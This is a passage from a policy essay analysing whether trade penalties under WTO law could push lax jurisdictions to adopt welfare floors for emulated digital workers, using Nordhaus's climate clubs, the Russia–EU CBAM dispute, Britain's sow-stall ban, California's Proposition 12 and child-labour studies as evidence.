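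The club could reply that the tariff works by changing the foreign government's policy, and that in the shrimp case the Appellate Body accepted that a country may make imports conditional on the exporting country's policies. It could add that a more precise charge is impossible if inspectors can't get into foreign data centers. This is a serious argument, because a tribunal deciding whether a measure is necessary considers only alternatives that the country could realistically use. But unlike the shrimp ban, the penalty tariff would not be limited to the product in dispute. It would also fall on an employer that fully met the floor, much as the American ban kept out shrimp caught with the right devices.

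Trade law lets governments reward club members more easily than it lets them penalize non-members. GATT allows countries in a free trade area to charge one another lower tariffs than they charge outsiders, if the agreement covers substantially all their trade and doesn't raise barriers to everyone else. GATS has a similar rule for services. A club could therefore make a welfare floor a condition of joining a new free trade area. But countries that already charge one another low tariffs would have little further reduction to offer.

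### The case against the EU's carbon charge

Russia has brought the first formal WTO challenge to CBAM. It requested talks on May 12, 2025, according to the Climate Litigation Database. The EU refused to hold them, citing the war in Ukraine, and blocked Russia's first request for a panel in July 2026. A member can block a panel only once, and the WTO set one up on September 25. No panel has yet ruled on whether CBAM is legal.

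Russia says that CBAM treats products differently according to their origin, exceeds the EU's tariff ceilings and restricts imports through its registration and reporting rules. It also calls the free emission allowances a prohibited export subsidy, because an industry's eligibility for them depends partly on how much it trades. S&P Global's *Russia targets EU carbon policies in WTO showdown* (2025) quotes Russia's claim that the measures restrict trade "under the pretext of climate policy."

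A charge for emulated work would share several of the features of CBAM that Russia is challenging at the WTO. Squire Patton Boggs' *Russia Brings WTO Claims Against CBAM and Other Countries Express Serious Concerns* lists the method for calculating embedded emissions, the default values and the verification requirements among these features. A ruling on them would be the best available guide to whether a tribunal would accept similar rules for embedded work.

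India and 17 other members, including China, the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, reserved the right to take part in the dispute as third parties, according to TPM Consultants' *October 2026* (2026). In November, Russia's economy minister put the number at more than 20, according to Interfax's *Решетников сообщил об интересе участников ВТО к спору России с ЕС*. Joining as a third party doesn't mean supporting Russia, and Down To Earth reports that some of these countries are introducing their own carbon border charges.

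The EU maintains that CBAM complies with WTO rules. *The International Law Reading of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, an academic article, largely agrees, though it criticizes the EU for not giving the least-developed countries special treatment. But the panel might say little about carbon charges if it decides the case on security grounds. In the EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, the EU's diplomats said the EU had effectively suspended its WTO obligations towards Russia to protect its essential security.

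### Rulings that a loser can block

A losing government can also block a panel's ruling by appealing it. WTO members adopt a ruling only after any appeal is over, and the Appellate Body can't hear appeals because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges. EFE's *La OMC crea un panel para dirimir la disputa UE-Rusia* reports that the United States refused to allow appointments for the hundredth time at the September meeting, and that the CBAM case could stall too.

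Governments have used this. In February 2026 the United States appealed a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits. South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026) says the appeal sent the decision "into a legal void." The EU appealed a ruling on its duties on Indonesian biodiesel in September 2025 (Bahamas Trade Info, *EU appeals dispute panel report regarding duties on imports of biodiesel*, 2025). The EU and some other members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the agreement binds only the countries that join.

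A club could therefore impose an illegal tariff and appeal if it lost the case. The United States already uses tariffs to penalize other countries' policies. A law signed in September 2026 lets the president impose tariffs of up to 100 percent on goods from certain countries that buy Russian oil or gas. In November the United States blocked a first request for a panel on its tariffs on Brazilian goods, as McLoone reported in *US Blocks WTO Review Of Sweeping Tariffs On Brazil* (2026).

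But a lax jurisdiction could retaliate just as freely, and the club would have no working appeals court to stop it. Nordhaus's results depend on outsiders not retaliating. Weak enforcement helps countries with large markets most, whether they are inside the club or outside it.

Small countries had limited power even when the WTO's dispute system worked. The United States kept its gambling laws after losing a case to Antigua. Antigua asked to suspend trade obligations worth $3.4 billion a year in retaliation, but in 2007 an arbitrator allowed it to suspend at most $21 million a year, all of it in protections for American intellectual property.

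### Amending the rules or using the exceptions

Nordhaus would rather change trade law openly than fit his tariff into what he calls "esoteric exceptions". He worries that relying on these exceptions would cast doubt on the tariff's legitimacy and make it less durable. His "climate amendments" to international and domestic law would allow uniform tariffs on countries outside a climate treaty and forbid those countries to retaliate. He thinks requiring amendments would emphasize that climate change is an especially grave threat and that governments should not use the same approach for "every worthy initiative".

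Emulations might meet that standard if billions of them suffered. But Nordhaus's main justification is that a country's emissions damage other countries, whereas an emulation's suffering is confined to the data center. The main thing that crosses the border is cheap work, which usually counts as a benefit under trade law. A welfare club would have to argue that some mistreatment concerns all countries wherever it occurs, as governments now say of slavery.

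Amendments would also be very hard to pass. Every WTO member must accept a change to GATT's most-favored-nation rule, so a single lax jurisdiction could veto it. Two members alone prevented a longer extension of the e-commerce moratorium.

A waiver is more realistic. It formally needs the support of three-quarters of the members, though they normally decide by consensus. In 2003 they granted one for the Kimberley Process, whose participants trade rough diamonds only with one another, to keep out stones that finance rebel armies. That waiver covered a single product. A waiver for emulated work could be similarly narrow, but one for a tariff on all goods would put a much greater burden on the countries facing the tariff.

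For a product-level charge, using the existing exceptions is a stronger option than the amendment Nordhaus proposes. Governments could act without the consent of lax jurisdictions, and the shrimp and seal disputes show that they can correct a faulty measure without abandoning it. Nordhaus seems right, though, that the existing exceptions are a poor basis for a uniform tariff.

Some commentators fear that governments could use public morals to excuse almost any protectionist measure. ASIL's *Sealing the Deal* replies that the moral concern must be genuine and that the chapeau prohibits abuse. These safeguards are better at screening out insincere moral claims than misguided ones. A government that sincerely considered copying a mind sacrilegious could ban all emulated work, even from countries with excellent welfare floors, and it isn't clear that any of these rulings would prevent the ban.

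If trade law allowed uniform tariffs for moral reasons, a country that disapproved of another's slaughterhouses could tax everything the other country sold. The danger is smaller if a country can restrict only the products it objects to. It could then keep out emulated work, but it couldn't tax the exporter's cars.

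## Would the penalties be strong enough to change a lax jurisdiction's choice?

A club could probably push a small jurisdiction into adopting a cheap welfare floor if its economy depended on selling emulated work to club members. The club would have far less influence over a large economy that used most of its emulated work at home, because a tariff applies only to exports. It would also lack an advantage of climate clubs, whose members recover some of their costs through reduced climate damage. A government that doesn't care about emulations would get no such return from protecting them.

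### Concern in place of damage

Unlike carbon emissions, which harm every country, mistreating an emulation directly harms only the emulation. It affects other countries only because cheaper work undercuts their producers and because some of their people object to the mistreatment.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) defines a moral public good as something that many people want for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit personally. An end to factory farming is one example, and decent treatment of emulations is another, because people object to their mistreatment. Free-riding tends to leave such goods underfunded.

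In Nordhaus's formula, a country will pay up to its share θ of the worldwide harm γ. The formula still works for emulations if concern replaces damage. Let γ be the most that all governments together would pay to prevent an hour of unrested work, and let θ be one government's share of that amount. A government acting alone would again pay up to θγ, but θ would no longer depend on the size of its economy. Every large economy suffers some climate damage, whereas a country with a fifth of the world's output could have no concern for emulations.

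Suppose governments would together pay 50 cents to prevent an hour of unrested work, and a rest rule costs 25 cents an hour, as in the earlier example. If ten governments are equally concerned, each will pay up to 5 cents, so none will act alone, even though the rule is worth twice its cost. If only five of the ten care, each will pay up to 10 cents, and still none will act alone. But those five would gain by splitting the cost at 5 cents each. As Forethought points out, people who share a concern can make such deals among themselves even when others don't share it.

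A government might adopt a floor at home anyway, because its voters care most about emulations in their own country. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values benefits to the nation 100 times as much as a good that everyone values, and who would rather pool resources with a billion fellow nationalists than with ten billion people worldwide. So a strict floor at home is weak evidence that a government would pay to protect emulations elsewhere.

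Governments indifferent to emulations would be harder to recruit than governments reluctant to join a climate club. In Nordhaus's example, the United States gets back nearly a third of what it spends on extra emissions cuts, through reduced climate harm at home. An indifferent government would get nothing back, so the penalty would have to outweigh the full cost of meeting the floor.

Nordhaus also finds that every region would prefer a club with penalties and a modest carbon price to having no penalties. Even regions that stay out would prefer it, because they gain more from other countries' emissions cuts than they lose to the tariffs, as long as the tariffs aren't too high. A lax jurisdiction that doesn't care how emulated workers are treated would get only the tariffs, so it would have good reason to oppose the club from the start, including in negotiations over trade rules.

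Some governments might also pretend not to care. Forethought worries that people who expect to be asked to help pay for a moral public good could change their values to avoid it. A government could do something similar by declaring emulations ordinary software and discouraging research into whether they suffer. That wouldn't protect it from a tariff, which would depend on its laws, but it could excuse the government from contributing to the club's costs or help it demand a larger payment for joining.

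### The most a tariff can take

In his model of tiered climate clubs, Iverson measures a trade penalty as a share of the target country's GDP. The country complies if the penalty is at least as large as the net cost of complying. For a lax jurisdiction that is indifferent to how emulated workers are treated, the net cost is the full cost of meeting the floor.

A tariff can cost a country at most the tariff rate times the value of its exports to the club. Its exporters can always cut their prices until customers in the club pay the same as before. Their sales then don't fall, and the country loses only the amount of the price cut. If they have a better option, such as selling elsewhere, the loss is smaller.

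Suppose a lax jurisdiction's exports to the club are worth 15 percent of its GDP. If the floor would cost it 10 percent of GDP, the tariff has to be at least 67 percent, which is 10 divided by 15. If the floor would cost it 1 percent of GDP, the minimum tariff is about 7 percent.

These minimums are too low for an expensive floor, because customs officers charge the tariff on the reduced price. With a 100 percent tariff, an exporter can keep the customer's price at $100 by charging $50, so it loses $50, not $100. If the floor costs a share f of GDP and exports to the club are a share x, the tariff has to be at least:

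tariff = f / (x − f)

When x is 15 percent, the cheaper floor still needs a tariff of about 7 percent, but the expensive one needs a tariff of 200 percent. If the floor costs as much as the country earns from exports to the club, no tariff is high enough.

Both floors could be the same rest rule, which adds 25 percent to the cost of an hour of emulated work, in different economies. The rule costs 1 percent of GDP if such work makes up 4 percent of GDP, and 10 percent if it makes up 40 percent. Hanson expects emulations to do most of the work in the economy he describes, so a 40 percent share isn't extreme.

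Employers that already sell at cost can't cut their prices without losing money, and some would stop exporting. But those sales earned no profit, so the country loses little if it can use the hardware for something else. The limit leaves out temporary disruption, such as data centers that sit idle while their owners look for new customers.

Actual losses are likely to be well below the limit. Nordhaus's 2 percent tariff, for example, would cost the United States $10 billion a year. American exports of goods and services were about $2.1 trillion in 2011, so the limit would be 2 percent of that, or roughly $42 billion, about four times the estimated loss. If the same ratio held for the invented jurisdiction, even the cheaper floor would need a tariff of about 36 percent, and no tariff would be enough for the expensive one. The ratio probably changes as tariffs rise, so this is only a rough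 estimate.

Nordhaus's climate policy was also much cheaper than either floor. In his example, the United States spends $11.9 billion a year on cutting emissions, or about 0.08 percent of its 2011 GDP of roughly $15.5 trillion. A floor that cost 1 percent of GDP would be about 13 times as expensive. At a carbon price of $100, the United States would spend around $190 billion, or 1.2 percent of GDP, and at that price even a 10 percent tariff failed to bring every region into the club. So his finding that small tariffs work doesn't apply to a floor that costs 1 percent of GDP or more.

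Farrokhi and Lashkaripour found that a tariff of 17 percent is typical of the rates that serve members best. By the formula above, a tariff of that size could cost the invented jurisdiction at most 2.2 percent of GDP. To impose a larger loss, a club would probably have to accept losses of its own.

### Why a matching border charge would not be enough

A charge modeled on CBAM would be even less likely to change a government's policy, because it would be no larger than the cost of applying the floor to exported work. Suppose a lax jurisdiction runs ten billion hours of emulated work a year and sells three billion of those hours to the club. At 25 cents an hour, its exporters owe $750 million. If the government imposed the floor on all ten billion hours, employers would pay $2.5 billion. The government would do better to leave its law alone and let exporters either pay the charge or give rest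 only to the emulations that serve club members.

The charge could still prevent undercutting in the home market, and it might improve conditions for the emulations who produce those exports. But to get the lax jurisdiction to change its law, the club needs a penalty larger than the amount employers there save by giving emulations less rest.

### Small havens and self-sufficient economies

How much a country depends on the club matters more than anything else in the formula. The table gives the lowest tariff that could make each floor worthwhile. Actual losses fall below the limit, so the tariff needed would be higher.

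| Exports to the club, as a share of GDP | Floor costing 1% of GDP | Floor costing 10% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7% | 20% |
| 30% | 3.4% | 50% |
| 15% | 7.1% | 200% |
| 5% | 25% | No tariff is enough |
| 2% | 100% | No tariff is enough |

Tariffs would work best against a small haven that hosted foreign companies' emulations and sold their work to rich countries. The top row somewhat understates the minimum tariff for such a place, because meeting the floor would also cost more in an economy that consisted mostly of emulated work. If such work made up 80 percent of GDP, the rest rule would cost 20 percent of GDP and the minimum tariff would be 50 percent.

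The haven would also risk losing its whole industry if it adopted the floor, since its employers might have come only because it had none. But a tariff above 25 percent would remove that attraction anyway, because work that costs $1.00 an hour in the haven would then cost a club member more than the $1.25 it pays at home. The haven would then have less to lose by changing its law, unless it could find customers outside the club.

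That depends on the club's share of world demand. Suppose a lax jurisdiction exports 30 percent of its GDP and the club accounts for half of the demand for those exports. Exports to the club are then 15 percent of GDP, and enforcing the expensive floor takes a 200 percent tariff. If the club grows to 80 percent of demand, the required tariff falls to 71 percent. If it shrinks to a third, which could happen if lax economies grew faster than its members, no tariff is high enough.

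Each new member therefore increases the penalty for every country outside, much as in Barrett's account of the Montreal Protocol. Iverson adds that a group of small countries probably has less bargaining power than one large country with the same total GDP, because the group has to agree on how to fight a trade war.

An economy run by emulations might not need to sell to the club's members. Emulations could write software, design machines and build virtual surroundings for themselves. They would still need electricity, computing hardware and people or robots to maintain it, but a large country might supply most of these itself. Bostrom and Shulman consider a more extreme version, in which fast-growing populations of robots and digital minds compete for resources in space. A society that could reach those resources might soon outgrow the others by far and leave them powerless in a conflict,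 in which case threatening it with tariffs would be useless.

The share of exports can also understate a country's dependence. A lax jurisdiction might sell little to the club but rely on it for advanced chips. The chips might cost only 1 percent of GDP, yet without them the emulated workforce could not grow and would shrink as old hardware failed. A large economy of this kind would be vulnerable to losing those imports, which a tariff on its exports would not affect.

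### Files move faster than treaties

The Montreal Protocol's first export ban started six years after the treaty, and the EU is taking 11 years to apply CBAM in full. But an employer could send its emulations abroad in an afternoon if it could rent computers there.

The need to build data centers would slow the move of emulated work to a lax jurisdiction, but perhaps not enough. Suppose the jurisdiction has 5 percent of the world's emulated work and doubles that share every year as companies build there. After three years of negotiations it would have 40 percent. The club would then face a much larger opponent, and the owners of the new data centers would lobby against any change. For an emulation running at 100 times human speed, those negotiations would last 300 subjective years.

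Governments could save time by passing the penalty into law before any company moved, with clear conditions for when it applies. Companies would then know about the tariff when they decided where to build. Bostrom and Shulman go further and suggest "treaty bots", AI systems that would carry out an agreement even when that required judgment. They think AI would be especially helpful in enforcing agreements, but are less sure how much it could help governments reach them. Some negotiations fail because one side gains from threatening to walk away, and better software might not remove that incentive.

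The same mobility would weaken the lax jurisdiction's position, because an employer that rents its computers can leave when the lease ends. The jurisdiction could lose its industry as quickly as it gained it, though the employers might move to another lax jurisdiction.

Bostrom and Shulman expect that organizations of selfless, closely aligned digital minds could spread across several countries and survive whatever a single government did to them. Penalizing one country that hosted such an employer would just shift work to its sites elsewhere. To reach the employer, the club would have to penalize every host country or target the employer's customers and property in member countries.

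### Penalties beyond tariffs

The limit on what a tariff can take doesn't apply to other penalties. A club could stop selling chips to a lax jurisdiction, exclude its banks from payment systems or refuse to let its companies invest in member countries. Cutting off its chip supply could do far more damage than taxing its exports, particularly if it has a large economy that sells little abroad.

But most of these measures would also hurt the members that used them. Unlike Nordhaus's tariff, a chip ban raises no revenue, and the members' chipmakers lose sales. Members would have to care enough about emulations to accept the loss.

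The club's members would also have to decide who bears the cost of the penalty. Every concerned member might want somebody to cut off a lax jurisdiction's chip supply, but the country that makes the chips would bear most of the financial loss. Protecting emulations, which started mainly as a leakage problem, would then become a free-riding problem inside the club. The other members could compensate the chipmaking country, which is the kind of deal Forethought thinks people with a shared concern should be willing to make.

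### Paying countries to join

A payment reduces the cost of the floor, so it also reduces the tariff the club needs. In the invented case with exports at 15 percent of GDP, a payment that covered half the cost of the expensive floor would lower the minimum tariff from 200 percent to 50 percent.

If the jurisdiction's GDP were $500 billion and the floor cost 10 percent of it, covering half the cost would take $25 billion a year. By comparison, rich countries agreed to put $1.3 billion into the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund over nine years. If the floor cost 1 percent of GDP, covering half would take $2.5 billion a year. That is conceivable for one jurisdiction, but it would be harder if many expected the same terms.

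Concern for emulations might not produce enough money to protect them, even if protection were cheap. Forethought notes that people today rarely give more to charity when they learn that some charities do an enormous amount of good per dollar. They behave as if they had set aside a fixed share of their income for moral causes. A government with a fixed aid budget would do the same. It might agree that sparing an emulation an hour of overwork for 25 cents is a bargain and still refuse to spend more.

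Payments could also encourage threats. Forethought warns that people who coordinate around a shared concern may become easier to threaten with something they all dislike, although it doesn't expect them to end up worse off overall. Emulations would make such threats easy. At $1.00 per subjective hour, running 10,000 of them around the clock at human speed costs about $88 million a year. A government could create them, give them no rest and offer to stop for a much larger sum. The club could reduce this danger by paying governments for passing and enforcing a law, not for each emulation they protected, and by refusing to pay to end mistreatment that began after the club announced its terms.

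Members could share technology instead of money. More efficient hardware would make rest cheaper in dollars, but if everyone had it, the percentage gap in costs would stay the same. If running an emulation cost 50 cents an hour instead of $1.00, the rest rule would cost 12.5 cents, still a quarter of the total. To narrow the gap, the technology would have to be available only to members or reduce how much rest emulations need. Software would be hard to keep within the club because outsiders would need only one leaked copy, but chips and maintenance contracts would be easier to withhold.

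### The problem of the first members

Nordhaus says there is no clear answer to how a climate club would get started. It could begin with a grand conference, or with a few countries that design the rules and then invite others, and it might take repeated failures to find a model that works. But his calculations suggest that a large country could go first at little risk. If the United States were the only member and charged every other country a 2 percent tariff, it would gain $23 billion a year from the tariff, about twice what it would spend on cutting emissions at a carbon price of $25.

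That result depends on nobody retaliating, which is especially doubtful when one country taxes the whole world. The first country with a welfare floor would also immediately start losing export customers to cheaper producers, and the tariff would help its companies only in the home market.

A small club would also need a higher tariff. If the founders account for a fifth of world demand, the jurisdiction that exports 30 percent of its GDP sends them goods and services worth 6 percent of its GDP, and enforcing even the cheaper floor would take a tariff of at least 20 percent. Once the club reaches half of world demand, about 7 percent is enough. The founders would therefore need the highest tariff at the start, when they are least able to withstand retaliation.

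They could avoid that stage by agreeing that no country's law would take effect until countries with, say, 40 percent of world imports had passed it. Forethought analyzes similar agreements between individuals, known as assurance contracts, and finds that one refusal stops the project if everyone has to sign, but if only some have to, each person can hold out in the hope that enough others will sign. In its models, such contracts usually fail in groups of thousands to tens of millions, unless the gains are enormous.

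Governments might do better because there are fewer of them and some are very large. The European Union or the United States could see that a 40 percent threshold would be difficult to reach without it, so it would have less reason to wait for others to act. In Iverson's model, a climate agreement can start with the EU and one of three partners: the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia. The United States and the EU gain by leading, but China does not. Different countries might lead on emulations, depending on which governments cared about how emulated workers were treated and which had emulation industries to protect.

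Another way to start small is Iverson's tiered design, which requires less of outsiders than of members. Suppose members must provide an hour of rest for every four hours worked, but outsiders only an hour for every 20. The outsiders' rule costs 5 cents per hour of work instead of 25. For a jurisdiction where the full floor would cost 10 percent of GDP, the weaker one costs 2 percent, and the minimum tariff falls from 200 percent to about 15 percent. However, outsiders could still undercut members by 20 cents an hour.

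Iverson expects critics to call his scheme "neocolonial bullying", since rich countries would be pressing poorer ones to help solve a problem the rich mostly caused. He replies that somebody has to apply pressure, and that the countries under pressure would gain the most because they would suffer less climate damage at a lower cost. That second argument wouldn't work for a lax jurisdiction that is indifferent to how emulations are treated, so the club would have to argue that it was protecting the emulations rather than benefiting their government.

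### A club or a single world authority

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that, under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could stop competition from gradually eliminating the kinds of beings people care about. He calls a world order with a single decision-making power at the top a "singleton", which need not be a world government. Bostrom and Shulman don't call for one in their joint paper, but they hold that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run digital minds, including private computers. A club would not reach all of that hardware.

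Shulman's 2010 paper gives another reason to doubt that a club would be enough. He argues that competition would favor "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson separates this into the argument that evolution generally leads to such groups because shared values make coordination easier, and the argument that emulations could form them especially easily. If Shulman is right, the club's toughest competitors would be workers who didn't mind going without rest. Shulman thinks superorganisms could increase the risk that human values are overridden, but also help solve global coordination problems.

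Worldwide control would remove the lax jurisdictions, but it would protect emulations only if whoever held power cared about them. Forethought generally favors letting governments tax people to pay for moral public goods, because it doubts that voluntary agreements can overcome free-riding. But it acknowledges that even in a democracy, goods that only a minority values may get no funding. If most of the world's voters were indifferent to emulations, a world government might set no minimum standards for their treatment, and there would be no outside countries to object. Employers might also create voters who support their interests. Bostrom and Shulman warn that one person, one vote can't survive if companies can mass-produce minds that support any cause.

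A bad world government could also be very hard to remove. Bostrom and Shulman expect advanced AI to make institutions extremely stable, and note that the same technology could enforce either minority rights or tyrannical rule. If a club failed, its members could try something else.

Assadi takes a middle position in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, which describes three ways to prevent competition from leading to a future that almost nobody would have chosen. These are a world government, strong coordination between states (which would include a powerful club), and a defensive advantage so strong that a community can ignore competitive pressure. Suppose a world government has a 30 percent chance of emerging, strong coordination has a 40 percent chance if it doesn't, and a defensive advantage has a 20 percent chance if both fail. The chance that none of them happens is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8,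 or about 34 percent. If competition always leads to such a future when all three are missing, that is the minimum chance of one.

Assadi also gives reasons to think competition is weaker than it looks. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, although he thinks this makes them less competitive. Rich societies can afford such choices for decades. A club might keep a welfare floor for as long, especially if it cost only 1 percent of GDP. But Assadi warns that this freedom may not last if population growth eventually pushes incomes back toward subsistence, and copying could make an emulated population grow very quickly.

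Hanson is the main skeptic about restraining competition, because of the surveillance it would need and because he doesn't regard the low-wage world as a disaster. Assadi is more worried about where competition leads, but agrees that trying to stop it might be impossible or might increase other risks.

These objections are stronger against limits on copying than against a welfare floor. Employers under a floor could still copy workers, compete on price and pay low wages, as long as they met the minimum. Club members could also keep their floors while other countries refuse to adopt one, provided they can defend themselves and charge for unrested work that enters their markets. They would need something closer to a world authority only if they wanted to protect every emulation, including those in countries that neither traded with them nor needed their chips.

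## Would trade penalties help the emulated workers themselves?

Trade penalties would help emulations whose employers responded by treating them better. The penalties could harm others, because an employer that lost its foreign customers might delete its workers or sell their work domestically. Whether the penalties helped overall would depend on how the club designed them and on whether the workers' lives were worth living. The closest evidence concerns farm animals and child workers, who also have little or no say in the trade that depends on them.

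### Britain's ban on sow stalls

Britain set a minimum welfare standard for pigs without applying it to imports. From January 1999, its farmers could no longer tether breeding sows or keep them in close-confinement stalls. Farmers in most other EU countries could use stalls until 2013 and sell the pork in Britain. In Parliament, a minister rejected a ban on imported meat from pigs raised on feed that British farmers could not use, saying it would break EU and WTO obligations (Hansard, 1999).

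The British pig herd fell by 38 percent in five years, from 8.15 million in June 1998 to 5.04 million in June 2003, according to Hansard (2003). The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *The English pig industry* (2009) reports that Britain produced 84 percent of the pig meat it ate in 1998 but imported more than half of it a decade later.

The ban was only one of several possible causes. Farmers Weekly's *Breeding sows fall 14%, confirms MAFF* (1999) reports that the breeding herd shrank by 9 percent between June and December 1998, before the ban took effect. Farmers had known the deadline since 1991, so some may have quit early to avoid paying for new buildings. But pig prices also slumped worldwide in 1998, and disease outbreaks closed export markets in 2000 and 2001. Pig World, a trade magazine, describes a rising pound and a glut of pork in Europe. Supermarkets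 that had promised to buy only stall-free meat then turned to cheaper imports.

The committee's figures suggest that the ban caused less than half of the gap between British and Danish pig production costs. In 2006 a kilogram of pig meat cost 108.2 pence to produce in Britain and 91.3 pence in Denmark. The industry's own body said that higher welfare standards added 6.4 pence, which would explain 38 percent of the gap. The campaign group Compassion in World Farming put the cost of moving sows out of stalls at 2 pence, or 12 percent of the gap. Danish sows were also more productive, weaning 25.9 piglets a year compared with 21.4 in Britain.

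The cost of converting farms was a more serious problem. In 1991 the government expected the whole industry to spend about £9 million, according to Hansard (1999). A later official estimate was £400 to £700 per sow, or £312 million to £546 million if every farm had to convert, based on the 780,000 sows Britain had in 1999. The committee concluded that the early ban was a significant factor in driving many farms out of business. That seems right, but nobody has isolated the ban's share of the decline, and a speaker in a 2011 debate said it was impossible to state precisely (Parallel Parliament, 2011).

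The ban still helped Britain's sows, keeping all of them (about 470,000 in 2008) out of stalls. Many of the foreign sows whose offspring replaced British pigs were still in stalls, but some British retailers required farms in Denmark and elsewhere to meet the British standard. Danish sources said this added 5 to 6 pence per kilogram. An import rule could have extended that requirement to the whole market.

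The risk would be greater for emulations than for pigs, because an employer could move the same emulations to a lax jurisdiction and take away their rest periods. British farmers who gave up pigs did not send their sows to Danish stalls.

### California's rule on imported pork

California voters approved Proposition 12 in 2018. It bans the sale of whole pork from breeding pigs that could not lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around freely, and from those pigs' immediate offspring, wherever the pork was produced (Justia, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, 2023). California imports almost all its pork, so most of the compliance costs fall on farms in other states.

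*Updated Evidence on the Impact of Proposition 12 on Pork Prices* (Lwin, Keller and colleagues, 2026) compares shop prices for pork in California with those elsewhere in the United States. After full enforcement of the law began in January 2024, the gap widened by 73 cents a pound. Pork loins went from 2 percent cheaper in California to 30 percent more expensive. The relative price of sausage, which the law exempts, did not change, so the law probably caused most of the other increases. California's share of national pork purchases fell from 8.5 to 7.1 percent.

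In 2024 UC ANR, the University of California's agriculture division, suggested that prices might fall as more farms complied. But the price gap was still wide in January 2026. Over the 25 months through that January, shoppers in California and Massachusetts, which has a similar law, paid an extra $403 million for pork. Farmers received about 30 percent of that, or roughly $10 per pig, and meatpackers kept 16 percent. The other 54 percent arose between the packing plant and the checkout. Customers for emulated work might likewise pay far more than the cost of the workers' rest, and so buy less emulated work.

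Many outside producers did comply. Lwin and colleagues estimate that packers slaughtered at least 11.95 million compliant pigs in that period. At the British rate of 21.4 piglets per sow a year, about 270,000 sows would have produced them. Compliant pork already made up 3.4 percent of wholesale volume before enforcement and averaged 5.3 percent afterwards, so the law may not have improved the lives of all these sows. If it caused only the increase, it helped nearly 100,000 of them. The true number is probably higher, since some farms had converted in advance.

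Suppliers could also meet the rule by sending California pork from farms that already complied, just as steelmakers might send their cleanest output to Europe. The Center for Humane Economy's *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026), a campaign document, says over 45 percent of American pork comes from farms without gestation crates, the American name for sow stalls. California and Massachusetts account for only 6 percent of the market. If all that pork qualified, compliant pork should not have stayed so expensive. But a farm can abandon crates and still give each sow less than the 24 square feet the law requires, and packers have to keep compliant meat separate.

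Pork producers challenged California's Proposition 12 as an unconstitutional burden on trade between states, but the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of their case by five votes to four in May 2023. The producers had not based their claim on purposeful discrimination against other states' businesses (SCOTUSblog, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, 2023). Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that California was imposing its "moral and policy preferences" on the rest of the country, and warned that other states could copy the approach on issues such as immigration and abortion (Howe, *Court upholds California animal-welfare law*, 2023).

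Straight Arrow News' *The $30M fight over pigs, pork and state power* (2026) reports that the House passed a farm bill in April that would override the law. The Senate committee's version left that provision out, and Congress had still not settled the matter by late November. Some farmers who comply with the law want to keep it. IBTimes UK's *I Could Lose My Market* (2026) describes a Missouri farmer who gets about 5 percent more for pigs he sells in California. A charge on emulated work could similarly gain support from some employers in a lax jurisdiction, because those that had already paid for rest and inspections would want to keep their advantage.

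Experts disagree about whether the rule is good for pigs. Vet Times' *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row* (2026) reports that the American Veterinary Medical Association calls the rule's requirements "not scientifically based" and thinks they limit vets' ability to care for individual animals. Unlike pigs, emulations could say which protections they wanted, though an employer might have engineered their answers.

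### When lost income means more work

Unlike pigs, many working children earn wages that help to support their families, so a penalty that reduces the family's income can push children into more work.

The economists Eric Edmonds and Nina Pavcnik found evidence for this in Vietnam, which relaxed its limits on rice exports in the 1990s. Their study, *The Effect of Trade Liberalization on Child Labor* (2005), used surveys of the same households in 1993 and 1998. Over that period the price of rice rose about 30 percent relative to other prices, but the increase varied by place. Child labor fell most where the price rose most. They estimate that a 30 percent rise reduced the share of children working by about nine percentage points, and that rice prices explain almost half of the overall decline in child labor.

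Higher rice prices made children's work on the farm more valuable, which gave families a reason to have them work more. But they also made many families richer, who could then afford to let their children stop working. The second effect was larger. A trade penalty that lowered the price of rice might therefore have increased child labor, although the evidence comes from a price rise and not a penalty.

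In *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation* (2020), Prashant Bharadwaj, Leah Lakdawala and Nicholas Li studied India's 1986 domestic ban on employing children under 14 in certain occupations. The ban exempted family businesses and did not cover most farm work. Using national employment surveys from 1983, 1987–88 and 1993–94, they compared children below and above the age limit, before and after the ban, and also looked at whether the children had siblings young enough for the ban to affect. Children's wages fell relative to adults', and children in affected families became more likely to work and less likely to attend school.

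A ban on child labour could push more children into work. Suppose a family needs 100 rupees a day, and the parents earn 80 and one child earns 20. After the ban, employers risk a fine for hiring children, so they offer to pay each child only 10. The family now needs two children to work. The effect could be different if the government enforced the ban everywhere or replaced the lost income.

A threatened trade penalty did similar damage in Bangladesh. In the early 1990s the US Congress considered banning imports made by children, and Bangladeshi clothing factories dismissed an estimated 50,000 child workers. UNICEF's *The State of the World's Children 1997* reports that some ended up in more dangerous work, such as crushing stones, or in prostitution. Under a later agreement, children who left the factories got schooling and a monthly allowance.

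### What would happen to an emulation that lost its export market

The Vietnamese result depends on parents who would prefer their children not to work. Bostrom and Shulman point out that companies and governments creating digital minds may lack normal parental sympathies. An employer that earned more from exports would probably buy more hardware and run more copies rather than give its workers time off. The result is therefore a weak argument against penalizing employers that own their workers.

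The argument is stronger where emulations support themselves. Suppose an emulation pays $1.00 per subjective hour for its hardware, including when it rests, and earns $1.60 for each hour it works. It has to work 15 hours of a 24-hour subjective day to cover its costs. If a trade penalty reduces its pay to $1.25, it has to work 19.2 hours, and at $1.00 it can never rest. Like the Indian family, it responds to lower pay by working more. A club could reduce this harm by exempting self-employed emulations that chose their own hours, if inspectors could confirm that the choice was real.

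An employer that owned its emulations would have other options. It could sell their work to domestic customers, where the club's penalty would not apply. It could also stop making new copies, delete the workers it had, or pause them. A paused emulation experiences nothing, so pausing it might do little harm if somebody later restarted it, but if nobody did, the result would be much the same as deletion.

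Some of the lost work would move to club members, where other emulations would do it with proper rest. The opposite happened to British pig farmers, who lost customers to farms with lower standards.

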